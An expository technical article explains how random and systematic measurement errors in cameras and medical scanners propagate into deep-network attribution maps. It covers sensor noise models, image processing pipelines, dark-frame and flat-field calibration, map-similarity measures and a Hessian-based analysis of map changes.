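# How measurement error in imaging systems affects explanations of deep networks

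## What attribution maps are and why measurement error matters to them

An attribution map scores each pixel in an image by its importance to a deep network's output. Engineers use these maps to find faults in networks, and doctors may use them to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. The network's prediction and the map both depend on the image that a camera or scanner recorded, and no instrument records a scene exactly. Errors in the recording can therefore change the map, sometimes without changing the prediction.

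Suppose a hospital scans a patient's liver twice within a few minutes. A radiologist cannot tell the two images apart, and a network labels both "malignant". The attribution map for the first scan marks tissue near the upper edge of the liver, but the map for the second marks a spot several centimetres lower. A clinician using the maps to choose a biopsy site now has two candidates. With only one scan, the clinician would have had one site and no sign of a problem. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) raised the same concern about pathology images in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*. A clinician may focus on the region that one map marks, even though the map of a nearly identical image with the same label marks a very different region.

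### From class score to map

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the pixel values of an image. An image classifier uses them to compute a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ it has learned, such as "malignant" or "benign", and predicts the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax function, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Attribution methods often explain the score rather than the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave a reason for using the score when searching for the image that best represents a class. The probability of a class can rise because the scores of other classes fall, even if its own score does not rise.

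An attribution method is the procedure that computes the map, and the simplest one is the plain gradient. Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b_c$, in which the size of each weight $w_i$ measures how much pixel $i$ counts. The score of a deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score. The map is therefore

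$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \right|,$$

and in a colour image each pixel takes the largest value among its colour channels. A pixel ranks high if a small change in its brightness would move the class score a lot.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, giving $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets this product as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output.

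The plain gradient and gradient times input both use the slope of the score at a single point, and that slope can be zero even when the input affects the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both methods assign zero to the only input.

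Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures each pixel against a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black one. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image and multiplies the average by the distance the pixel has travelled:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

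In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the whole rise in the output. Attributions computed this way add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and they found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5%.

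The choice of baseline affects the map. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for an image with a near-zero score and no content of its own. A black image and an image of pure noise both qualify. The convention of using black has lasted, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives a black image as its example of a baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues ran integrated gradients on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. The attributions fell on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, with positive values around the rim of each lesion and negative values inside it. The researchers concluded that the network relies on the lesion's boundary, and they expected retina specialists to use such maps to decide borderline cases. Such interpretations depend on the values of a few pixels, so it matters whether a second photograph of the same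 eye would support them.

Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the gradient at the last convolutional layer of the network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and produces a stack of grids, or feature maps $A^k$, each of which records where one kind of pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to obtain a weight, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive part:

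$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The ReLU is there because negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture. For two well-known networks, VGG and AlexNet, the result is a grid of only 14 × 14 cells, which software must enlarge before it can lie over the image. Such a map can point to a region of the liver but not to a single pixel in it.

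Two other common methods are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. LRP passes the score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among the neurons in proportion to their contributions. DeepLIFT does much the same with the difference between each neuron's activation and its activation on a reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that LRP reduces to gradient times input in networks whose layers are piecewise linear, provided the calculation includes the network's bias terms.

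Two attribution methods can give different maps even on a perfect image, and neither map has to be a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the input that limits the result, while a method from the theory of cost sharing gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. To isolate the effect of measurement error, researchers therefore have to keep the network, the method and the baseline the same and change only the image.

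### Random error, systematic error and the word "bias"

Measurement error is the difference between the value that an instrument records and the true value. Random error varies from one exposure to the next, and systematic error keeps its direction. For one pixel in exposure $t$,

$$y_t = x + b + e_t,$$

where $x$ is the true brightness, $b$ the systematic error and $e_t$ the random error, which averages to zero over many exposures. The difference shows when one averages $N$ exposures of a scene that does not move. If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of their average is $\sigma / \sqrt{N}$. Take $\sigma = 4$ grey levels and $b = 3$. After 16 exposures the random part is down to 1 grey level, and after 100 to 0.4. The systematic part is still 3. It need not be a constant, either: an instrument that reads 2% too high makes a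 larger error on a bright pixel than on a dark one.

Repeating a scan therefore reveals random error but not a constant offset. A hospital can scan the same liver twice and compare the two attribution maps to see how much random error changes them. But if the scanner adds the same offset to both images, the maps may agree perfectly and still differ from the map that an accurate image would have produced. To find the offset, the hospital needs to check the scanner against an object of known brightness or a better instrument.

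Systematic error is also called measurement bias, but "bias" has two other common uses in machine learning. Social bias is the unfair treatment of a group of people, for instance by a network that performs worse on one group's faces. A bias parameter is a constant that a network learns during training and adds to a weighted sum, such as $b_c$ in the linear score above. The network would have this parameter even if every camera were perfect. Here, "bias" on its own means measurement bias.

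### How to compare two maps

To say that an error changed a map, one needs a measure of the difference between two maps. Four are in wide use.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree in ranking all their pixels by importance. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important pixels that the two maps have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues used both measures, with k = 1,000 for their larger images.

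The other two measures compare values instead of ranks. L2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences between the two maps, and it equals 0 when they are identical. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from research on image quality, compares the average, spread and joint variation of the two maps within small windows. It equals 1 when the maps are identical.

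These measures can give contradictory results on maps with as few as four pixels. Let map A be the original, and let B and C be the maps after two different errors. The values in each map sum to 1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Map B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Map C | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In map B, the two most important pixels have swapped ranks by a small margin. In map C, the pixels keep the same order as in A, but nearly all the importance has moved to pixel 1. For SSIM, the comparisons with A below use the four pixels as a single window and set the small stabilising constants to zero.

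| | B against A | C against A |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0% | 100% |
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 100% |
| L2 distance | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| SSIM | 0.99 | 0.39 |

C has a perfect rank correlation with A, and B does not. But B is more than twenty times closer to A than C is in L2 distance, and it is also more similar to A by SSIM. B's top-k overlap with A depends entirely on whether k is 1 or 2. A report that a certain level of noise "halves the similarity" of maps therefore means little unless the reader knows the similarity measure and, for top-k overlap, the value of k.

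Rank correlation, top-k overlap and L2 distance also do not account for where pixels are. If the highest attribution shifts to an adjacent pixel, top-1 overlap falls to zero, just as it would if the highest attribution shifted to the opposite corner of the scan. Only the larger shift would matter to a clinician using the map to guide a biopsy. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also tracked the map's centre of mass, and found that its movement matched people's impression of how much a map had changed better than the other measures did.

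All of these numbers describe stability, meaning how little a map changes when its input changes slightly. They do not measure faithfulness, which is how well the map reflects what the network's output depends on. A program that returned the same picture of a circle for every scan would be perfectly stable but would show nothing about the network. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), who tested attribution methods on medical and other images in *EvalAttAI*, make the same distinction. They note that consistent maps may be useful, but that consistency does not show how much the marked pixels matter to the network. They also report that the field has no agreed way to measure faithfulness.

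### Where the question comes from

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) suggest that measurement error might disturb attribution maps, but only in a single clause of a paper that is mostly about something else. In the abstract of the version published by the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, they explain that small systematic changes to an input image matter because such changes "might be generated by adversaries or by measurement biases". An adversary here is a person who alters an image on purpose, for example to draw a doctor's attention away from a tumour.

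Their experiments addressed adversarial attacks. They altered the pixel values of photographs from two standard collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, in software, either at random or using an optimisation to find the alterations that changed the map most while leaving the predicted label the same. They used no camera or scanner and did not measure the errors of one.

The designed perturbations are easy to confuse with measurement bias because both are called "systematic". The 2017 abstract uses the word for perturbations that the experimenters designed, as opposed to random ones. In measurement science, a systematic error is one that an instrument repeats, whether or not anyone designed it. The random changes in the experiments, which moved each pixel up or down by a fixed amount, resemble a sensor's random error more than an offset or a faulty gain. The designed changes resemble neither, because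 an optimiser fits its perturbation to one image and one network, while a scanner with a wrong offset adds the same amount to every patient's image. The paper made a strong case that maps can change while predictions hold, but its remark about measurement biases was a conjecture.

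## How cameras and scanners distort what they record

Before an image reaches a network, light passes through a lens, a sensor measures it, and software converts the measurements into a picture. Each stage introduces errors. Sensor errors are the easiest to specify because engineers have measured each kind separately.

### A model of one pixel

When light falls on a pixel, some of its photons free electrons. The camera's electronics convert this charge to a voltage, amplify it and round it to a whole number, the grey level. A simple model of the value that pixel $i$ records is

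$$y_i = K(1 + g_i)\,N_i + d_i + o_i + r_i, \qquad N_i \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(\mu_i).$$

Pixel $i$ detects $N_i$ photons during the exposure, which free the same number of electrons, and $\mu_i$ is the average of $N_i$. $K$ is the gain of the whole sensor, in grey levels per electron, and $g_i$ is the pixel's own gain error, such as 0.01 for a pixel that is 1% too sensitive. The dark signal $d_i$ comes from electrons that heat frees even without light. The electronics add an offset $o_i$ and a fluctuating read noise $r_i$.

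*Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes* (Lyu, Goossens and colleagues, 2022) describes the sensor of a Google Pixel 4a phone in the same way, multiplying a Poisson count by a gain error. The dark signal and read noise also appear in EMVA 1288, the European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring industrial cameras (EMVA, 2021).

| Term | Kind of error | What it depends on |
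|---|---|---|
| Photon count $N_i$ | Random (shot noise) | Grows with the square root of brightness |
| Gain error $g_i$ | Systematic | Its effect grows in proportion to brightness |
| Dark signal $d_i$ | Systematic on average, with a random fluctuation | Exposure time and temperature |
| Offset $o_i$ | Systematic | Camera settings, such as amplification |
| Read noise $r_i$ | Random | Electronics, not light |

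Shot noise arises because photons arrive at random. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) describes it as a fundamental limit that even a perfect sensor cannot avoid. The variance of a Poisson count equals its average, so a pixel that collects an average of 10,000 electrons per exposure has a shot noise of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ electrons. If the pixel is also 1% too sensitive, it has a gain error of 100 electrons. Averaging 100 exposures cuts the shot noise to 10 electrons but leaves the gain error at 100.

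Whether shot noise or gain error is larger depends on how much light a pixel can collect. The two are equal when $\sqrt{\mu} = g\mu$, or $\mu = 1/g^2$, which is 10,000 electrons for a gain error of 1% and 2,500 for 2%. Konnik and Welsh (2014), in *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*, give 1 to 2% as the typical range for the two main types of sensor. But Lyu and colleagues measured only 0.54% on their phone, whose pixels hold at most 6,000 electrons. A full pixel on that phone has a shot noise of about 77 electrons and a typical gain error of 32. The gain error becomes the larger of the two only when at least six exposures are averaged together.

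The 2021 physics-based model leaves out gain errors on the grounds that modern cameras respond more evenly. This is reasonable for dim scenes. If a pixel collects 100 electrons, its shot noise is 10 electrons, while a 1% gain error changes the reading by only one. Read noise also matters more than gain error at that level. On the phone it was about 3 electrons, going by the voltages that Lyu and colleagues report. In an ordinary single photograph, random error therefore usually outweighs differences in gain between pixels. Those differences matter more in bright scenes on sensors whose pixels can hold many electrons, and when someone averages many exposures.

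### Patterns that stay with the sensor

Pixels vary in dark level, which engineers call dark-signal non-uniformity, and in gain, which they call photo-response non-uniformity. Together these variations make up fixed-pattern noise, though EMVA prefers the term "nonuniformity" because the pattern, unlike noise, does not vary over time.

The EMVA standard separates the pattern from the random error with only two photographs of an evenly lit surface. Subtracting one from the other cancels the pattern, and half the variance of the difference is the variance of the random error. To find the variance of the pattern, one multiplies the two images' deviations from their means, pixel by pixel, and averages the products:

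$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i^{(0)} - \bar y^{(0)}\big)\big(y_i^{(1)} - \bar y^{(1)}\big).$$

Independent random errors average out in this product, but a deviation that appears in both images does not, because it is multiplied by itself. An offset shared by all pixels has no effect, because the calculation subtracts each image's mean.

Some pixels have a dark signal far above the average. Photographers call them hot pixels, and Konnik and Welsh call them dark spikes. They appear as bright dots in the same places in every long exposure. EMVA sets no threshold at which a pixel counts as defective, because people can work with an image that has a few odd pixels but some algorithms cannot. In many sensors, the pixels in each column share an amplifier, and small differences between amplifiers produce vertical stripes. EMVA calls row and column patterns "very nasty" because they are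 easy to see and disturb many image-processing operations. The gain pattern is specific enough to identify an individual camera, and a network may learn to recognise it.

Sources disagree about how much the dark pattern changes with temperature. Konnik and Welsh state that the dark signal doubles with every 6 to 8 °C, so a camera that warms by 21 °C would have roughly eight times as much. EMVA dropped the doubling formula from the 2021 release of its standard because many modern sensors do not follow it. *Learnability Enhancement for Low-light Raw Denoising* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats the dark pattern of modern sensors as stable within the normal range of temperatures. But *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) still lists temperature and exposure time among the causes of errors in a camera's black level. It is safest to measure the sensor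 in question.

The black level is the value that a sensor produces in total darkness. The camera records it in the image file, and software subtracts it. If the recorded value is wrong, every pixel keeps the same small offset, which changes the picture's colours as well as its brightness. Suppose a dark grey object gives raw values of 10 in red, 20 in green and 10 in blue, because the sensor is more sensitive to green. The camera corrects for this by doubling red and blue, which gives 20, 20, 20. With a leftover offset of 5, the raw values are 15, 25 and 15, and the same correction gives 30, 25 and 30, so the grey object looks purple. Mohammadi and colleagues describe purplish tones of this sort in the dark parts of low-light photographs, where software may amplify the values, including the offset, 100 to 200 times.

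### What the lens adds

Every lens spreads a point of light over a small patch of pixels, so the image becomes a weighted average of neighbouring points. Suppose a row of pixels has true values 100, 100, 200, 200 and continues at the same levels on both sides. If each pixel receives half its own light and a quarter from each neighbour, the camera records 100, 125, 175, 200. The error is zero in the flat areas and 25 grey levels on each side of the edge. It is systematic, since a second exposure at the same focus would show the same blur, but its size depends on the scene. When Lyu and colleagues photographed edges at 0.3 and 0.5 metres, the spread was wider for whichever edge was out of focus.

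Lenses also deliver less light to the corners of the picture than to the centre, an effect called vignetting. On the Pixel 4a, brightness fell by about 70% between the centre of the sensor and a point 3 millimetres away, close to the corner. The manufacturer's lens model had predicted about 60%. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to the tiny lenses on top of the pixels, which the model left out. Vignetting also makes the corners noisier. A pixel that receives 30% of the light has 1.8 times as much shot noise relative to its signal.

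### From raw values to a photograph

So far the random errors of different pixels have been independent, but few networks receive such data. A camera's software converts the sensor's raw values into a finished picture, and *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the usual steps: subtracting the black level, demosaicing, denoising, white balance, colour correction, tone mapping and compression. The order of demosaicing and denoising varies.

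Demosaicing is necessary because each pixel of an ordinary colour sensor sits under a red, a green or a blue filter and measures only one colour. Software estimates the other two from nearby pixels. In the simplest method, a missing green value is the average of its four green neighbours. If each neighbour has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average has a variance of $\sigma^2/4$, and its covariance with any one of the four is also $\sigma^2/4$. The correlation between the estimated pixel and a measured neighbour is therefore

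$$\frac{\sigma^2/4}{\sigma \cdot \sigma/2} = 0.5 .$$

*How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much better demosaicing methods correlate the noise in neighbouring pixels. The tests added independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels to simulated raw images. The correlation between the noise in adjacent pixels was close to zero before demosaicing and 0.25 to 0.43 after the classic Hamilton–Adams method, depending on the colour and direction. RCNN, a more sophisticated method, kept it to 0.09 to 0.15, but the correlation between the noise in red and in green rose to 0.90, compared with 0.48 for Hamilton–Adams. As a result, the noise changed from a mixture of coloured specks to mostly light and dark specks.

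Demosaicing also adds errors. When Guo and colleagues reduced the added noise to 1 grey level, the finished images still differed from the true ones by 3.2 to 5.1 levels, depending on the method. Most of that was interpolation error, which would recur in every photograph of the same scene from the same position.

Denoising averages pixels that the software classifies as similar, which reduces random error but makes the remaining error more correlated. It can also erase fine texture, which is a systematic loss. Standard denoisers assume independent noise and do badly when the noise is correlated. When Guo and colleagues denoised images after demosaicing, they got the best results by setting the denoiser for noise 1.5 times as strong as the noise they had added.

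White balance multiplies each colour, including its noise, by a constant. The tone curve then brightens dark areas to suit human vision, often by raising each value to a power, so a constant error in the raw file varies with brightness in the photograph. With a power of 1/2.2 on a scale of 0 to 255, a raw value of 10 becomes 58.5 and a raw value of 13 becomes 65.9, so an offset of 3 levels grows to 7.4. At a raw value of 200, the same offset shrinks to 1.6.

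Random error changes in a similar way. Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, followed the noise of a Canon EOS 30D through these steps. In the raw file, the noise variance rises linearly with the true brightness $u$, as $\sigma^2 = A + Bu$. After the tone curve, noise no longer rises steadily with brightness.

In the last step, compression, a JPEG encoder splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Rounding a single strength changes all 64 pixels together. Bammey and colleagues found that this step reduces the total noise, partly because the rounding removes weak fine patterns. The remaining noise is less independent from pixel to pixel, and *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) names compression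 as a frequent cause of spatially correlated noise. The independent random changes that Ghorbani and colleagues made are therefore closer to the noise in a raw file than to the noise in the JPEG photographs that most image classifiers receive.

Processing can turn random error into systematic error. For example, if a black pixel has a read noise of 3 grey levels, its raw values scatter evenly above and below the black level, and their average is correct. But software usually clips values below black to zero. This removes the negative errors and leaves the positive ones, so the average rises to $3/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.2 levels. Averaging more exposures doesn't remove this error if the values are clipped first.

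Even reference images can contain such errors. The clean images in SIDD, a widely used collection for testing denoisers, were made by merging many frames. Mohammadi and colleagues found colour distortions in these images, which they trace to the way the raw frames were processed. Networks trained on these references reproduce unrealistic colours.

### Medical scanners

Much of the pixel model also applies to the CT (computed tomography) scanner that would produce the liver scan in the opening example. The scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and computes a slice from the fraction that gets through. If $N_0$ photons set out along a line and $N$ arrive, the absorption along that line is $p = \ln(N_0/N)$. Since $N$ has a relative error of $1/\sqrt N$, the random error of $p$ is also about $1/\sqrt N$. Halving the X-ray dose raises this error by 41%. Measurements through large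 patients and dense bones are noisier because fewer photons get through. Each pixel of the slice combines measurements from many angles, so the noise in a CT image is spatially correlated from the start.

A gain error in one element of a CT detector can affect more of the image than a faulty camera pixel, which spoils only one dot. If the element reads 1% too high, the logarithm turns this into a constant error of about −0.01 in $p$ at every angle. In the usual design the detector rotates with the X-ray tube, so the element always measures lines at the same distance from the centre of rotation. The error therefore appears in the computed image as a ring around that centre, and the ring can cross healthy tissue.

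MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) records radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in a strong magnetic field. Its best-known systematic error is the bias field, which arises because the scanner's coils do not excite and receive signals equally well everywhere. The recorded image is the true image $x(\mathbf r)$ multiplied by a smooth function of position $b(\mathbf r)$, plus an error $e(\mathbf r)$, so $y(\mathbf r) = b(\mathbf r)\,x(\mathbf r) + e(\mathbf r)$. The same tissue therefore looks brighter near a receiving coil than far from it. The patient's body also alters the bias field, so calibrating the scanner once with a test object is not enough. Instead, software estimates $b(\mathbf r)$ from each image by assuming that it varies slowly, and may also remove a real gradual difference in tissue. MRI also has an effect similar to clipping. Most images show only the strength of the signal, which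 cannot be negative, so a region with no signal has an average brightness of about $1.25\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each of the signal's two components.

Ultrasound images and optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which are made by scanning the retina with light, are covered in a grainy pattern called speckle. Each pixel receives waves from many small structures in the tissue, and it is bright where the waves arrive in step and dark where they cancel. When the structures are numerous and randomly placed, the standard deviation of the intensity equals its mean, so even uniform tissue looks heavily mottled. Because speckle comes from the interference of the waves, a perfect detector would record it too, though some machine-learning papers call it sensor noise.

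Speckle is also hard to classify as random or systematic error. It looks random, but it stays the same between exposures if neither the probe nor the tissue moves, so repeating the scan under those conditions neither reveals it nor averages it out, just as with a constant offset. Operators reduce it by combining images taken from different angles or at different frequencies, because the waves interfere differently in each.

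### Dark frames and flat fields

The standard way to correct a sensor's fixed pattern needs two extra sets of images. For the dark frames, the photographer covers the lens and takes several exposures with the same settings as the picture. Their average $D_i$ contains the dark signal and offset of each pixel. For the flat fields, the photographer takes several pictures of an evenly lit surface, whose average $F_i$ shows how strongly each pixel responds. If $R_i$ is the raw value in the picture to be corrected, the corrected value is

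$$C_i = (R_i - D_i)\,\frac{m}{F_i - D_i},$$

where $m$ is the average of $F_i - D_i$ over all pixels. When the flat fields have a different exposure time from the picture, they need dark frames of their own.

For example, two pixels might record different values when both should record 1,000. The first is 2% less sensitive than it should be and has a dark level of 10, so it records 990. The second is 2% too sensitive and has a dark level of 30, so it records 1,050. On a flat surface with a true value of 2,000, they record 1,970 and 2,070. Subtracting the dark levels leaves 1,960 and 2,040, which average 2,000. Subtracting the dark levels from the original readings leaves 980 and 1,020. Scaling these by the flat-surface values gives $980 \times 2{,}000/1{,}960$ and $1{,}020 \times 2{,}000/2{,}040$, which both equal 1,000.

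Sensors with a curved response need another step first. *Practical Noise Modeling for SPAD Intensity Imaging* (2026) deals with sensors that detect single photons. Each pixel registers at most one photon per very short frame, so in bright light the sensor misses any others that arrive in the same frame. The correction first estimates the true count from the number of frames with a detection, then subtracts the dark signal and multiplies by a gain map. Finally, it replaces known bad pixels with the average of their neighbours, so these pixels look normal but contain no measurement.

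Calibration leaves all the shot noise in place and adds a little more noise. Subtracting a single dark frame raises the read noise by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, while subtracting an average of 16 dark frames raises it by only 3%. Flat fields also correct vignetting, but they brighten the noise in the corners along with the image. Calibration doesn't remove blur, because neither dark frames nor flat fields record how the lens spreads light from one pixel to the next.

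The correction is also less accurate when the calibration frames and the picture are taken under different conditions. Mohammadi and colleagues note that accurate calibration in low light has to account for amplification, exposure time, sensor temperature, aperture, lens and filter. They avoid calibration by training a network to estimate the black-level error from the noisy image itself, and report better colours than other methods that need no calibration. Their method corrects the offset that all pixels share and leaves the differences between pixels to the denoiser.

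An uneven flat field introduces a new systematic error. If the surface was 2% brighter on the left, every corrected picture will be about 2% too dark on the left. EMVA warns that it is difficult to light a sensor evenly enough to measure such gradual variations. A flat field also corrects only differences between pixels, so a camera whose pixels all read 5% too low will still do so afterwards.

These corrections have to be made before the tone curve and JPEG encoding are applied. The formula assumes that a pixel's value rises in proportion to the light, and *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) points out that processed photographs no longer have that direct relation to the number of photons. EMVA likewise excludes images that have already been demosaicked, denoised or sharpened from its linear measurements. A laboratory that has kept only JPEG files can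 no longer subtract a dark frame from them correctly, even if it still has the camera.

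## How an input error carries through to an attribution map

Calibration never removes all of the measurement error, and the remainder enters the network with the image. How much this error changes the attribution map depends on how much the network's gradient changes when the image changes slightly. For the plain gradient, a short calculation shows which errors matter. The same calculation needs some extra terms for integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

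### The Hessian rule

Let $\delta$ be the error, a list of $d$ numbers, one for each value in the image. The gradient map consists of first derivatives of the class score $S$, so second derivatives describe how the map changes. The Hessian $H$ is the table of all these second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 S / \partial x_i \partial x_j$. For a small error,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta .$$

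The attribution of pixel $i$ changes by $\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$. An error in one pixel can therefore change the attribution of another pixel that the sensor recorded perfectly.

Ghorbani and colleagues used this approximation to explain why their attacks worked, but it holds for small errors from any cause. An error can change the gradient map only if the network is nonlinear. In the linear model they began with, $S = w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ for every image and the Hessian is zero, so a sensor error $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$ but does not change the gradient map.

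The simplest model that meets this condition applies one curved function to a weighted sum, $S = g(w \cdot x)$. Its gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and the relative change in the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = (w \cdot \delta)\,\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)} .$$

Tiny errors in many pixels add up to a large change only if they line up with the weights. Suppose that all the weights in $w$ have the same size and that their squares sum to one. If the error $\delta$ is $+\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and $-\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative, then $w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\sqrt d$. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$ values, so the product is about $388\,\varepsilon$. If the signs of the errors are random instead, most of the terms cancel and the size of the product is typically about $\varepsilon$.

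However, the right-hand side of the formula is the same for every pixel, so the error multiplies all the attributions by one common factor. This doesn't change their ranking, or the map once it is scaled to sum to one, as Ghorbani and colleagues scale theirs. The example explains why high-dimensional images amplify errors but not why different pixels become important. That can happen only if the score combines at least two units with different weights.

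In their appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues analyze a network with score $S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j \cdot x)$, whose weight vectors $w_j$ are at right angles to each other. The map changes most when the error points along the weight vector with the largest value of $|v_j\, g''(w_j \cdot x)|\,\|w_j\|^2$. The score changes most when the error points along the gradient, which is a weighted sum of all the weight vectors. An error can therefore change the map a lot and the score very little. They also computed the angle between these two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a trained network with smooth activations, and concluded that the direction that most changes the map can be orthogonal to the one that most changes the prediction.

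### Shift and scatter

Let $\delta = b + e$, where $b$ and $e$ now list the systematic and random errors of all the pixels. The random part has a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose diagonal holds the noise variance of each pixel. Putting this into the rule gives a change of $Hb + He$. Over many exposures, the map shifts by $Hb$ on average and scatters around the shifted position with covariance $H\Sigma H^\top$. The expected squared L2 distance from the error-free map is

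$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H\delta\|^2 = \|Hb\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma H^\top),$$

where the trace, tr, adds up the variances of all the attributions. Averaging $N$ exposures before computing the map divides the trace term by $N$ and leaves $\|Hb\|^2$ as it was.

A two-pixel example shows how a small sensor error can reorder an attribution map without changing the prediction. If the score is $S = x_1 x_2$, the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, so each pixel's attribution equals the value of the other pixel. For a true image of (0.50, 0.52), the map is (0.52, 0.50) and pixel 1 ranks first. If the sensor reads pixel 2 too low by 0.04, the recorded image is (0.50, 0.48), the map is (0.48, 0.50), and pixel 2 ranks first. The score only falls from 0.26 to 0.24, so a network that predicts "malignant" above 0.20 still predicts it. An offset shared by both pixels does less harm in this example. If both read 0.04 too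 low, the map is (0.48, 0.46) and pixel 1 still ranks first.

Zero-mean noise leaves the average gradient at (0.52, 0.50), but with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.04 in each pixel, pixel 2 wrongly ranks first in 36% of single exposures. Averaging 16 exposures reduces this to 8%, and averaging 100 reduces it to almost zero.

Averaging makes the wrong ranking more common when the sensor also has the offset of −0.04. Pixel 2 then wrongly ranks first in 64% of single exposures and in nearly every average of 100, so the averaged map is more repeatable but less accurate in its ranking. Averaging 16 exposures reduces the noise's contribution to the expected squared change in the formula from 0.0032 to 0.0002, but leaves the offset's contribution at 0.0016.

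Many attribution maps show the absolute value of the gradient. Taking absolute values before averaging over noisy images turns random scatter into a systematic error, much as clipping does in a camera. If a pixel's true gradient is zero and noise scatters it with standard deviation $s$, the average absolute value is about $0.8s$, so an unimportant pixel appears somewhat important. Averaging the images first, or averaging the signed gradients, avoids this error.

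Correlated noise can change a map more or less than independent noise of the same strength. For example, the score $S = \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2)^2$ depends on the contrast between two neighbouring pixels. If each pixel has noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the two errors have correlation $\rho$, the expected squared change in the gradient map is $4\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Simple demosaicing produces a correlation of 0.5, which halves the change. For $S = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2)^2$, which depends on total brightness, the expected squared change is $4\sigma^2(1+\rho)$, so the same correlation makes it 50% larger than with independent noise. An experiment that adds independent noise to finished photographs may therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of real camera noise.

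### Random errors and the worst direction

To compare ordinary noise with the most damaging error of the same length, it helps to split $H$ into its eigenvectors. These are directions at right angles to each other, and an error of length $r$ along the $i$-th one changes the map by $r|\lambda_i|$, where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue. White noise, which is independent and equally strong in every pixel, spreads its squared length evenly over all $d$ directions. Its expected squared effect is therefore

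$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H\delta\|^2 = \frac{r^2}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i^2 .$$

Suppose $k$ of the eigenvalues have the same size $\lambda$ and the rest are zero. White noise then typically changes the map by $r\lambda\sqrt{k/d}$, while the worst error changes it by $r\lambda$. The worst case is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d/k}$, which is about 39 for $d = 150{,}528$ and $k = 100$.

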